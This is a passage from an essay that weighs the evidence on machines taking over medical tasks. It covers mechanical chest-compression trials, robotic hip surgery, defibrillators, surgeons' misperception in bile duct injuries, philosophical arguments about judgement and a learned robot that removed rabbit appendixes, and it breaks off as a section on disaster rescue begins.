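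One secondary result in PARAMEDIC looked worse for the machine. The adjusted odds ratio for surviving in good neurological condition was 0.72, with a confidence interval (0.52 to 0.99) that just excludes 1. Drennan, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *2025 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations*, found that the difference is no longer statistically significant when the odds ratio is converted to a risk ratio, and that it was not significant before adjustment. The result is a reason for caution about the machine, but it does not prove that the machine causes harm.

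Two teams pooled all five trials. Gates and colleagues, whose figures Poole and colleagues report, counted 12,206 patients and found an odds ratio for survival of 0.89, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.02. Tang, Gu and Wang (2015), in *Mechanical versus manual chest compressions for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, counted 12,510 and found that the machine reduced the chance of leaving hospital alive by 12 per cent, with an interval from 1 to 22 per cent, which would mean 11 fewer survivors per thousand patients. The two estimates are almost the same. The teams seem to disagree about whether the machine does harm only because the first interval includes no difference and the second narrowly excludes it. The totals differ mainly because Gates and colleagues included 767 patients from Hallstrom's trial and Tang and colleagues included all 1,071.

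Drennan and colleagues later counted eleven trials, including some inside hospitals, and decided not to pool them because they differed too much. That seems wise, since an average would mix two machines that move the chest in different ways. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the machines separately, they found lower survival with the AutoPulse but not with the LUCAS, though they warn that the AutoPulse result comes from only two trials. So the LUCAS, which meets the guideline targets, did about as well as people who often miss them, but nobody has shown that it did better.

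### Why better compressions did not save more people

The explanation researchers mention most often is the pause while the crew fits the machine. The crew has to slide a plate under the patient and attach the piston or band, usually while nobody is pressing on the chest. *Cardiac Arrest*, a review of technology in resuscitation, explains why even a short pause matters. Manual compressions produce at best 30 per cent of normal blood flow. If they stop for a few seconds, the pressure in the main artery falls almost to nothing, and the rescuer needs several compressions to build it up again.

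The physiology is convincing, but the trials do not show that these pauses cancelled out the benefit of better compressions. In CIRC, crews compressed the chest for 80.4 per cent of the first 20 minutes with the machine and 80.2 per cent by hand, so the machine group lost no time over that period. This average could still hide a badly timed pause. A pause of 39 seconds, typical for one service, takes up only about 3 per cent of 20 minutes, but it may do most harm if it comes at the start. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which patients on a machine went without blood flow for more of the first five minutes, but this does not show that the pauses caused any deaths.

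A delayed shock could also do harm. Crews who fitted the machine before using the defibrillator gave the first shock 2.1 minutes later in Hallstrom's trial and 1.5 minutes later in LINC. In a Dutch registry cited by the American Heart Association, each minute of delay was associated with a 6 per cent lower probability of survival. The first shock stopped the chaotic rhythm in 93 per cent of patients who received it within six minutes, but in only 75 per cent of those who waited more than sixteen. Both trials measured the delay, but it is less certain that the delay explains the deaths, because LINC patients treated with the machine survived as often as the others, and slightly more of them recovered well.

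LINC is hard to interpret for a different reason. Crews in its machine group also followed a changed routine, giving a shock without first checking the heart rhythm and then checking it every three minutes. The trial therefore compared two ways of running a resuscitation, one of which used a piston. The new routine may have helped enough to hide harm from the delay, or done enough harm to hide a benefit from the machine's compressions.

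PARAMEDIC found no benefit from the LUCAS, but only 60 per cent of the patients assigned to the machine received it. Difficulties with new equipment and training explain about 15 per cent of the cases in which crews did not use it. The missing treatment would shrink any real difference between the groups, though a second analysis that allowed for it reached much the same result. In CIRC, the crews had intensive training and supervision, so their manual compressions were probably better than most patients get. This is a good reason not to generalise from CIRC to a poorly trained service. It applies less to PARAMEDIC, which tested ordinary British crews.

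Injury is a less likely cause of the different result. In a non-inferiority trial, Koster and colleagues randomised 374 patients to the LUCAS, the AutoPulse or manual compressions and looked for serious damage to internal organs. The LUCAS did not increase such damage, but they could not rule out an increase with the AutoPulse. The three large survival trials found no difference in injuries between mechanical and manual compressions.

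The simplest explanation may be that slightly better compressions do not save many people. Survival also depends on why the heart stopped, how long the patient lay there before help came, and how soon a shock followed. If those factors cause most deaths, a machine could improve every compression and still change the outcome for very few patients. This explanation would fit the LUCAS results well, but none of the trials can confirm it because, as Tang and colleagues complain, they reported too little about the quality of the compressions patients received.

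### Stairs, ambulances and the 2025 guidelines

Most cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home, and a crew may have to carry the patient down a staircase. One service measured how long chest compressions stopped during this move, before and after it introduced a machine to do them. When crews did compressions by hand, the median pause was 270 seconds, and some pauses lasted more than ten minutes. With the machine, crews paused only to fit it, for a median of 39 seconds.

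This study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed, and it measured pauses, not survival. But the difference is very large and the reason is obvious, because a person can hardly press on someone's chest while carrying them round a bend in the stairs. In a moving ambulance, a crew member who stands up to do compressions also risks injury or death in a crash. Poole and colleagues describe the evidence on the quality of manual compressions in ambulances as mixed, and they argue for using the machine there mainly on safety grounds. A helicopter may not have room for a person to do compressions.

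A chest-compression piston is therefore no better than a fresh crew on a living-room floor, but much better than a crew on the stairs. It makes the same movement in both places, while people find it harder to do compressions well on stairs. The piston has a similar advantage in a hospital when compressions must continue while doctors open a blocked heart artery, because a rescuer leaning over the patient gets in their way.

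The 2025 guidelines follow this pattern. The American Heart Association does not recommend routine use of chest compression machines, but allows crews to consider one where manual compressions would be difficult or dangerous, if they strictly limit interruptions while fitting and removing it. Drennan and colleagues, writing for the international committee whose reviews national bodies use for their guidelines, suggest against routine use inside or outside hospitals, but accept the machine as a reasonable alternative where good manual compressions are impractical or put the crew at risk. They also discuss the cost of the machines and of training people to use them, which is hard to justify without better survival. They think services that already use the machines routinely need not stop, because the evidence is too weak to justify telling them to.

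The evidence from inside hospitals is more limited and less consistent. In a Chinese trial of 150 patients, 33 per cent of those treated with a machine survived, compared with 15 per cent of those treated by hand, but a later trial of 127 patients found no benefit. A Japanese study of 6,537 patients in emergency departments found much lower survival with the machine, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.40. Doctors in that study chose which patients got the machine, and they may well have chosen those whose resuscitation had already gone on longest.

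To avoid delaying the shock, Berg, Bray and colleagues (2025), who summarise the international recommendations, suggest setting up the machine only after the crew has checked the heart rhythm and given any shock needed. This approach is simple and sensible, but it still needs testing, as Drennan and colleagues list the effect of timing among the unknowns.

### A robot that cut bone more accurately

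To replace a hip, a surgeon removes the worn end of the thigh bone and presses a metal stem into the hollow of the shaft. The surgeon normally shapes this hollow with hand rasps. ROBODOC, which first operated on a patient in 1992, instead milled it with a rotating cutter, following a plan the surgeon had made from a CT scan. Its successor is the bone-milling TSolution One, which Lee and colleagues placed at level 3 of their scale.

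In *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomised 154 patients, 74 to the robot and 80 to hand surgery. Where the robot finished its work, the legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 centimetres, compared with 0.96 after hand surgery, and the stem tilted from its intended line by 0.34 degrees instead of 0.84. The robot's patients also had slightly better scores for function at six and twelve months, but not at two years.

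The other results were much worse. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18 per cent), and the surgeons had to finish by hand. Of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61, and nobody in the manual group, needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a marked limp. In all eight operations, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Robotic operations also took about 25 minutes longer.

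Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on damage to the muscle. This is plausible, since a rigid cutter needs a clear path to the bone, while a surgeon with a rasp can work around soft tissue. But they saw the tendons only of patients who had to return, so they could not compare them with those of patients who were doing well. The comparison of 61 with 80 also leaves out the 13 failed cases, which weakens the protection randomisation gives. Leaving them out did not create the difference, though, because even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the rate for everyone assigned to the robot would be 15 per cent, against 4 per cent for hand surgery.

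Other trials of the same robot were more favorable. An American trial that Bargar, Bauer and Börner described in 1998 found better fit and position with ROBODOC and no difference in hip scores. Three thigh bones broke during the manual operations and none during the robotic ones. In Japan, Nakamura, Sugano and colleagues compared 75 hips prepared by the robot with 71 prepared by hand. The robotic group scored slightly better after two and three years but not after five, and after ten years there was no difference in scores or in how long the implants lasted. Bargar and colleagues reported in 2018 that after about fourteen years no stem had come loose in either group, and that the robotic patients had slightly better pain scores.

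A robot can therefore cut bone without tearing tendons. The tears seem to have depended on how a particular team gave the robot access to the bone and which version of the system it used. But the long follow-ups give little evidence that a more accurate cavity makes a noticeably better hip. Surgeons with rasps left gaps that a radiologist could see on an x-ray, but those gaps hardly mattered for most patients.

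Someone who thinks matched performance is enough can reply that in both cases the testers defined the task too narrowly. If the task is to shape the cavity without harming the muscle around it, the robot in Honl's trial did not match the surgeons. If the task is to keep blood flowing from the moment the crew arrives, a machine that takes 39 seconds to fit does not match a pair of hands. This reply is fair, and it preserves the principle that equal performance gives equal results, but it makes line 1 harder to establish. Before the trials, compression depth and the fit of a stem looked like sensible tests of success. Researchers learned what else the task included by watching patients, after the machines had passed those tests.

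### A machine that took over the judgement

The automated external defibrillator (AED) makes a judgement and leaves the physical work to a person. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical signal and decides whether a shock would help. Doctors and paramedics used to make that decision by looking at the trace. It is a judgement on the definition used here because it settles both what the situation is and whether to act. The AED is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that machines can be used safely only if people keep the judgement.

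Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004) tested AEDs in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. They recruited more than 19,000 volunteers in 993 places, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, across 24 regions of North America. They randomly assigned each place to have volunteers trained in CPR alone or in both CPR and the use of an AED. Thirty people survived to leave hospital after 128 cardiac arrests in the places with AEDs, compared with fifteen after 107 in the places without. The AEDs gave no inappropriate shocks.

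Few people survived in either group, and the reported ratio of 2.0, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.77, compares the number of survivors. As a share of arrests, survival was 23 per cent with the devices and 14 per cent without. Only two of the survivors collapsed in residential buildings, so the benefit was almost entirely in public places, where fewer than a fifth of American cardiac arrests happen. The trial compared volunteers who had an AED with volunteers who had to wait for an ambulance, so it did not test the device against a cardiologist.

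Hallstrom led both this trial and the early AutoPulse trial. The AED made an expert's decision available minutes before an expert could arrive, so patients got their first shock sooner. The AutoPulse improved on a movement the crew could already make, but with it, patients got their first shock two minutes later. On this evidence, knowing whether a machine takes over a movement or a judgement doesn't reliably predict whether it helps.

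The AED's decision was unusually easy to automate, though, because the input is a single electrical signal and the only choice is whether to shock. Engineers can collect thousands of recordings from real patients, have cardiologists label each one, and test the device on all of them before anyone's life depends on it. In 1997 a group led by the cardiologist Richard Kerber proposed that a device should detect more than 90 per cent of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation, the most common chaotic rhythm, and withhold a shock from more than 99 per cent of normal rhythms. Developers of surgical robots have no comparable library of abnormal ducts. An AED also doesn't decide whether to start resuscitation, when to give up or whether to move the patient.

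People still make those decisions, and some are difficult. A person in cardiac arrest may gasp at first, and bystanders often mistake this for breathing. Bystanders used an AED in only 7.9 per cent of cardiac arrests outside hospital in 2024, according to the American Heart Association, which aims to have one applied before the ambulance arrives in more than 20 per cent by 2030. Reliable devices go unused because nobody recognises the emergency or knows where to find one.

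### Changing the work around the machine

The psychologists Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) offer a general explanation in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a type of list engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work between the two. Such a list might give steady compressions to the machine and the conversation with the family to the paramedic. Dekker and Woods object that it treats the work as separate pieces, as if a machine could take over one and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that this never happens, because the machine creates new tasks and people adapt to it, acquiring new strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned.

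Once a crew has a chest-compression machine, somebody must decide when to stop compressing by hand and fit it, and must then check that it stays in place, because the piston can slide towards the abdomen during transport. The crew must also time defibrillator shocks around the machine, and Drennan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether to pause it before a shock. But the paramedic who would have been pressing on the chest has both hands free. With ROBODOC, the surgeon no longer rasped the bone but had to plan from a scan, keep soft tissue away from the cutter and be ready to finish by hand, which happened in almost one operation in five.

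The AED has given even more people work that did not exist when only a doctor or a paramedic could read the heart's rhythm. Berg and colleagues discuss whether owners should lock AED cabinets, since a lock slows the rescuer and theft is rare. Emergency dispatchers now tell callers how to find and use an AED, which helps some rescuers and confuses others. In one study, drones carrying AEDs reached 81 per cent of the patients to whom operators sent them. They arrived before the ambulance in 67 per cent of those deliveries, by an average of three minutes.

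The claim is a limited argument against replacement because Dekker and Woods do not give a way to predict which changes will follow or how large they will be, and the changes may be good. Public defibrillators altered the work of volunteers and dispatchers, and more people survived. A defender of the machine can accept all of this and ask only that researchers compare whole crews with and without the machine, as the large trials did. But the results then apply to the routine that those crews followed. If services now wait until after the first shock to fit the LUCAS, their results may differ from PARAMEDIC's, even though the piston still moves as it did in 2015.

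## Surgical judgement and whether it can be separated from the surgeon's movements

An automated defibrillator uses one electrical signal to determine whether a shock is needed. A surgeon removing a gallbladder has to make many decisions, often based on what the last few movements have uncovered. If the surgeon could make these decisions without performing the movements, a machine could do the cutting and clipping. Otherwise, a machine that took over the movements would also have to take over some of the judgement.

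### The decisions in a gallbladder removal

The surgeon first has to decide whether to operate. Many people with gallstones never have any trouble from them, so stones on a scan are not a sufficient reason for surgery. The surgeon has to work out whether the stones explain this patient's pain, how likely another attack is, and whether the patient's heart and lungs can cope with an anaesthetic. A patient with mild symptoms may prefer to keep the gallbladder, in which case the surgeon should not operate.

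Once the camera is inside the abdomen, the surgeon lifts the gallbladder and clears the fat and fibrous tissue around its neck, where the cystic duct and cystic artery run. Before closing any clip, the surgeon must decide whether the anatomy is clear enough. A common standard, the *critical view of safety*, requires the surgeon to free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver and see only two structures running into the gallbladder. A surgeon who still has doubts can inject dye into the ducts and take an x-ray (a cholangiogram).

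The surgeon's decisions and movements are hard to separate at this stage, because the surgeon identifies the tubes by dissecting them. Each stroke of the instrument exposes a little more anatomy, which determines where the next stroke should go. A recording of the movements alone would show a surgeon teasing tissue apart for ten minutes, but not that the surgeon was testing a guess about which tube was which.

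The surgeon also makes decisions that are not part of any mechanical task, such as how fast to go and whether to continue through keyhole openings. Converting to open surgery gives a better view and lets the surgeon feel the tissue, but it leaves a larger wound and slows recovery. Al-Kubati (2010), in *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, found that surgeons at one hospital converted 43 of 336 keyhole operations, or 12.8 per cent. If inflammation has fused the tissues together, the surgeon may remove only part of the gallbladder, or put in a drain and stop.

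### A perfect clip on the wrong duct

In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 operations in which a surgeon had injured a major bile duct. They had the surgeons' notes, x-rays, records of later repairs and, for 22 operations, unedited videotapes. For each injury they asked whether the surgeon had misperceived the anatomy, lacked knowledge or made a poor decision, or mishandled the instruments. They traced 97 per cent to misperception and 3 per cent to faulty technique.

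In the most common type, 61 per cent of the total, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it on purpose. Tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the common duct seemed to run straight into it, as a cystic duct would. Clearing tissue from the duct strengthened the illusion, because the duct then moved with the gallbladder. In a smaller group, the surgeon made the same mistake with a duct from the right side of the liver, rather as Boyd did.

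A different surgeon performed each of the 22 taped operations, and Way and colleagues judged the skill adequate in every one, with little bleeding and clean dissection. Someone who scored only the movements would have passed most of them. A machine that reproduced those movements exactly would have injured the same patients, because a clip can be straight, tight and steady and still close the duct that drains the liver. The patient may then need a major operation to connect the liver to the bowel.

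The tapes contained clues that the supposed cystic duct was a different duct. In every operation of the most common type, following it downwards would have shown it passing behind the duodenum, the first part of the bowel, where a cystic duct does not go. Some clips were too short to close the duct completely. In eight operations the camera showed the duct above the cut, leading up to the liver. Four of the eight surgeons noticed it, and Way and colleagues found nothing on the tapes to explain why the others did not.

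Extra information did not always help. Surgeons took 60 cholangiograms routinely, and 43 of these showed the injury, but the surgeons read only nine of the 43 correctly. When they took the x-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some of those injuries may have been more obvious, but one would also expect this gap from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice evidence that fits a belief and discount evidence against it. Stewart and Way later examined this tendency in 280 injuries in *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*. Opening the abdomen did not reliably correct the mistake either. Surgeons did so in 33 of the 252 operations because they could not see well enough, but discovered the injury in only six of them.

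Way and colleagues say that these injuries stem mainly from misperception, not from errors of judgement. They count a decision as an error of judgement only if the surgeon departed from the accepted way of doing the operation or should not have attempted it as keyhole surgery. The definition used here is wider and includes deciding what the situation is, so mistaking the common duct for the cystic duct is a failure of judgement, even if the surgeon was careful and well trained.

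The figure of 97 per cent depends on how the team classified the cases. They counted an injury as misperception whenever the surgeon deliberately cut a misidentified duct, or damaged an unseen duct while believing it was a safe distance away. A stricter reader might blame some of these injuries on a decision to cut before checking. The patients had been referred to the team, so they may not be typical. The team also knew about each injury when they watched the tapes. But other work supports the broad finding. Dekker and Hugh (2008), in *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, attributed 42 of 49 injuries to misidentified ducts, and *Prevention of bile duct injury* concludes from several studies that the main causes are not technical.

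This is strong evidence for those who doubt that a machine can replace a surgeon. A robot that made every movement perfectly would prevent only about 3 per cent of injuries like these if a surgeon still had to identify the duct. But the evidence also leaves room for the opposite view. The surgeons failed to recognise a shape in an image because the human visual system fills in what it cannot see, and a machine need not share that weakness. Way and colleagues expect more from technology than from further training. They put the injury rate at about one per thousand operations, lower than the commonly quoted rates, and suggest this may be near the limit of what people can achieve. Training does not seem to have solved the problem since. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* reports that major injuries still occur at a steady rate after more than three decades of keyhole surgery.

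### When surgeons slow down

A surgeon who has removed hundreds of gallbladders does much of the work without thinking about each movement. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) argues that expert judgement lies partly in knowing when to stop working automatically and think hard. The surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues then studied how surgeons make this switch in practice.

*'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010) reports interviews with 28 surgeons at four hospitals. The surgeons said they sometimes decided before an operation when to slow down, either because a step is always delicate, such as tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, or because a scan had shown something odd. At other times they slowed down for something they could not plan for, such as finding that a tumour had stuck to the tissue around it. They also thought that fatigue and confidence affected whether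 they slowed down.

Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, added 147 hours of observation of five surgeons performing 29 operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. When surgeons slowed down, at one extreme they stopped the operation altogether, and at the other they carried on while attending to some small event, which the team called fine-tuning. The team also described "drifting", in which a surgeon stayed in the automatic mode when the situation called for more thought, and made an error or nearly did.

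Engineers could quite easily program a robot to make the planned pauses, such as stopping before the first clip until a surgeon or a second system had confirmed the critical view. The unplanned pauses are harder, because the machine would have to detect that the case in front of it was exceptional. A machine doesn't get tired, but it can still drift by continuing the usual steps on anatomy unlike anything in its training.

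These studies describe how surgeons think but do not measure whether slowing down prevents injuries. Unplanned slowing would probably not have helped most of the surgeons Way and colleagues studied, because nothing looked wrong to them. A planned check has the advantage of not depending on the surgeon having doubts. Leung and Moulton (2010), in *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases*, question whether mental short cuts are always the main explanation for such errors, and also look for social and psychological pressures on the surgeon.

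A further study, by St-Martin in Moulton's laboratory, makes it harder to say what a machine should match. He showed videos of gallbladder removals to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 of them, and asked them to think aloud as if they were watching in the operating room. He then compared the moments at which they became concerned. They agreed closely about some moments, but the main finding was how much they differed, and St-Martin suggests that there may be no "gold standard" of surgical judgement.

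Testing whether a machine is functionally equivalent to a surgeon requires a standard to compare it with. If ten experts become concerned at ten different moments, a machine could match one of them and differ from the other nine. A defender of functional equivalence can answer that the machine only has to fall within the range of competent surgeons, or that testers should count injured ducts and ignore moments of concern. The second answer seems better to me, because a wide range would let almost any machine pass.

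However, St-Martin's surgeons were watching somebody else operate. Two surgeons who worry at different moments may still clip the same duct. His study also shows that recordings of movement can leave out the reasons for it. A surgeon may spot a dangerous structure and steer around it without doing anything an observer would notice. A machine that learned from the recording would learn the surgeon's path but not why the surgeon took it.

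### Why judgement might resist automation

In *What Computers Can't Do*, published in the 1970s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that some human skills depend on having a body. He began with how people recognise things. What a detail looks like to them depends on what they take the whole to be, so they do not recognise the whole by first listing its details and then adding them up. The same hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if they think the apple is wax, and like moisture if they think it is fresh.

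Dreyfus holds that this grasp of the whole is a bodily skill. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly, until at some point control passes to the body. The driver then has a flexible readiness to respond, rather than a set of memorised rules that run unconsciously, and can handle situations that no rule covers. Dreyfus argues that a digital computer cannot recognise things in this way, because it has to start from definite details and combine them by definite rules.

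His description fits bile duct injuries well. After mistaking the common duct for the cystic duct, surgeons interpreted the next duct they met as an extra duct or as scar tissue. Way and colleagues think the loss of active touch is the most important reason this mistake became common with keyhole surgery. A surgeon can feel the edge of a gallbladder by hand through the tissue that covers it. This supports Dreyfus's claim that people recognise things partly through the body, but it also narrows the gap between surgeon and machine, because a keyhole surgeon too has to rely largely on a video image.

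The weakest step is the claim about computers. Dreyfus was writing about programs for which people had to spell out the features and rules. One of his examples was speech recognition, which then worked for only a few speakers and a few sounds. Telephones can now recognise the speech of strangers. He also conceded that people could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like a human's. His argument therefore applies to one type of computer program and does not rule out a machine with a surgeon's judgement.

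*Ways of Going On* (Collins, de Vries and Bijker, 1997) applies to medicine a distinction that Collins and Kusch (1998) develop at book length. In a *mimeomorphic* action, such as squeezing a clip shut, people try to do the same thing in the same way each time, or would be content to. In a *polimorphic* action, such as breaking bad news to a patient, the right behaviour varies with the context and with what it means to the people involved. The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues argue that machines can copy some mimeomorphic actions but no polimorphic ones, because people learn polimorphic actions only by living in a society. They warn against confusing this limit with physical difficulty, which also keeps machines from some mimeomorphic actions.

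Even if a surgeon's movements are mimeomorphic, not all of the surgeon's judgement is clearly polimorphic. The common bile duct drains the liver whatever anybody believes about it, and recognising it is difficult because tissue is confusing, not because the answer depends on social convention. The decision to operate is different, because whether a frail woman of 85 should have her gallbladder out depends on what she fears, how she weighs pain against risk, and what she means when she says that she can't go on like this. If Collins and colleagues are right, a machine might learn to identify the duct and still be unable to decide whether she should have the operation. They made this claim before computers were trained on vast amounts of human conversation, and a defender of machines could argue that such training supplies some of what people get from living in a society.

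In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses "reckoning" for the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and he includes newer systems that learn from data. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarises his idea of judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, more computing power would not turn reckoning into judgement, because the obstacle is how algorithms relate to the world.

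"Judgement" has a more demanding sense in Smith's account than it does here, so a machine could decide correctly that a tube is the cystic duct and still only be reckoning in his sense. It is also unclear whether what he adds would protect the patient at this step, since the surgeons who cut the wrong duct were presumably as committed to their patients as other surgeons. His account is more persuasive about what happens next, when something does not fit. A surgeon who cares whether her mental picture matches this patient has a reason to go back and check. But engineers can also program a machine to check, and if it checked whenever a good surgeon would, Smith would have to explain how the patient was worse off.

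Aurélien Guéroult, who is training as a vascular surgeon in London, gives more practical reasons for doubt in *Surgery and the limits of the robotic ideal*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas. A driverless car has satellite positioning and a detailed map of streets that rarely change. A surgical robot would need a new map for every patient, accurate to the millimetre, of organs that move and that connective tissue often hides. It would also have to make decisions that surgeons take decades to learn. Guéroult can imagine a robot that defers to a surgeon when it is unsure, but points out that it would still have to identify the options.

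Guéroult argues that nobody can standardise surgical decisions, because surgeons fit them to the patient, but he allows that engineers might train a machine on thousands of hours of film. He notes that machines already take blood about as accurately as people, and he thinks a robot that removes harmless skin lesions is within reach. He concludes that a robot will not perform whole operations by itself any time soon, but he does not claim that this is impossible. His conclusion is a forecast about engineering, which experiments could disprove.

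### What a machine can learn from examples

Dreyfus's computer needed somebody to state the features of a duct, but a neural network does not. Researchers show the network many images with the right answers, and adjust its internal settings until its outputs match those answers. It may then recognise a duct even though no surgeon or engineer could write down how. According to this reply to Dreyfus, nobody needs to put a surgeon's skill into rules, even if nobody ever will. The Johns Hopkins robot supports the reply for ordinary anatomy on a laboratory bench.

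But the network depends on the answers that people give it. An x-ray or a repair operation can often show later what the anatomy really was. The surgeon's notes are less reliable. In three-quarters of Way and colleagues' cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. If engineers used notes like these to label recordings, they would teach the network that some common bile ducts are cystic ducts.

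The decision to operate is even harder to learn from records. When a surgeon removes a gallbladder, nobody finds out how that patient would have fared without the operation. Patients who kept their gallbladders are not a reliable comparison, because surgeons chose different treatment for them and they probably differed from the start. A network trained on these records would learn what surgeons usually decide, which may not be what is best for the patient. Randomised trials can provide a fair comparison, but only for the kinds of patient who take part.

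Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested learned movement and learned recognition in live animals. In Seoul, the team, which included employees of a robotics company, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing a rabbit's appendix, totalling about 135 minutes. Nearly all were rehearsals without electric current, because the surgeon could divide the appendix only once in each of the four rabbits. The team then trained a network to steer two robot arms using the endoscope's image and the positions of the instruments.

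The network received only the last 0.2 seconds of information, which is too little to tell whether the robot should be reaching for the appendix, lifting it, bringing up the cutting instrument or cutting. So the team built a second network to work out the phase of the operation from the video. When they tried it on a dead rabbit, it typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. In the live operations, the surgeon chose the phase by pressing a key.

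The surgeon chose the phase, and the robot removed the appendix in three of four new rabbits. Each removal took 15 to 34 seconds from the first approach to the final cut, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one arm at the start, before the network had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. With only four animals, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

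The phase predictor agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of the steps, about the same as the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four phases at random. The judgement was easy by surgical standards, since anyone who had watched the operation a few times could probably say whether the robot was lifting or cutting. The robot had learned the movements well enough to operate on a living animal, even though the predictor had not learned to tell how far the operation had got.

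Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of camera, which made the endoscope images in the live operations differ from those in the training recordings. If they are right, recordings from more cameras might solve the problem, and the failure is not evidence that machines cannot learn such judgements. Their simulations suggest that the camera was not the only problem. The simulated robot completed its approach to the tissue in 81 per cent of attempts when given the correct phase, but in only 38 per cent when it relied on a predictor trained on the simulator's own images. Each condition had only 16 attempts, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

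The simulations are also evidence against the assumption that closer imitation makes a better surgeon. The team measured how far the movements of each version of the network differed, on average, from the surgeon's recorded ones. As they let more of the network adapt to the recordings, this difference fell from 0.152 to 0.142 on their scale, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. An average over thousands of small movements can improve while the few that matter get worse. Choosing the version that best matched the surgeon would have meant choosing the most dangerous one.

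### Three ways to divide the work

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* describes a teleoperated humanoid that removed gallbladders from two pigs. In both operations, one senior surgeon controlled it from a console and decided when the anatomy was clear. No clip applier fitted the humanoid, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and clipped the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. They had also agreed in advance to abandon the robot if the pig became unstable, if they could not see or reach well enough, or if the machine could not continue safely.

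The robot's performance depended heavily on its operator. In a laboratory test in which surgeons used the humanoid to move pegs across a board, senior surgeons took 273 seconds on average and junior surgeons took 765. Even when a surgeon makes every decision, the robot's body affects which decisions the surgeon has to make. The humanoid had a limited reach and drifted out of position, so the team had to recalibrate or move it eight times with the first pig and four times with the second. People who worked with it said that its limits demanded extra vigilance from the surgeon.

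In laser eye surgery, the surgeon makes the main decisions before the machine starts. The surgeon measures the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and turns away patients whose cornea is too thin or irregular, because the laser could weaken it until it bulges. For the other patients, the surgeon chooses the settings, docks the laser to the eye and supervises the programmed sequence, which Gumbs and colleagues rate at level 4. The laser could carry out that sequence perfectly on an eye that should not have been treated, just as a surgeon can place a clip perfectly on the wrong duct.

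| Decision or action | Humanoid, two pigs | Laser eye surgery | Seoul robot, four rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the patient | Nobody had to; the animals were part of an experiment | Surgeon | Nobody had to; the animals were part of an experiment |
| Finding the target | Surgeon, throughout the operation | Surgeon, by measuring and docking the eye | Surgeon places the instruments; the network steers from there |
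| Moving to the next step | Surgeon | Programmed sequence | Surgeon, by pressing a key |
| Making the movements | Robot, copying the surgeon's hands; people placed the clips | Laser | Robot |
| Stopping | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon or an automatic limit |

Laser eye surgery, which is routine, separates judgement from movement most cleanly, because the surgeon can measure the cornea in advance and cutting it rarely reveals anything that calls for a new plan. Bone milling works for a similar reason. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon cannot make every decision before the dissection starts, because the dissection provides the evidence for those decisions. A robot could still take over once a surgeon has exposed both tubes and confirmed what they are, which is about where the Johns Hopkins robot started.

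The Seoul experiment suggests a closer partnership, in which the robot moves and the surgeon supplies a small but essential judgement during the operation. This worked for operations lasting half a minute. In a longer operation, the supervising surgeon would have to notice a mistake in time, and the bile duct injuries are a reason not to assume they would. If the robot approached the common duct as though it were the cystic duct, the surgeon would see the same misleading image that has led surgeons to make that mistake with the instruments in their own hands.

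A second opinion from a machine would help most if the machine did not make the same mistakes as the surgeon. Researchers could test this without risk to patients by running a recognition system on recordings of operations in which the surgeon cut the wrong duct, and counting how often the system raised an alarm before the surgeon placed the first clip. They would also have to run it on recordings of uneventful operations, because surgeons would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off in every operation.

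## Disaster rescue: what rescuers decide and what robots do

A surgeon starts with one patient and usually a scan. When an apartment block collapses, the rescue team doesn't know how many people are inside, where they are or who is alive. Like surgeons, rescuers have to decide whether to begin and when to stop, but they decide for many people at once, and a mistake can kill the rescuers too.

### From search to extraction

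A rescue team first walks round the collapsed building, asks the utility companies to cut off the gas and electricity, and finds out from neighbours who was at home. It searches with dogs, cameras on poles and microphones that pick up tapping. After locating someone, the team props up the structure with timber, breaks through concrete, and raises slabs with jacks or inflatable bags. A medic may crawl in to treat the casualty hours before the others can clear a way out. The team then straps the casualty to a stretcher and carries them over the rubble.

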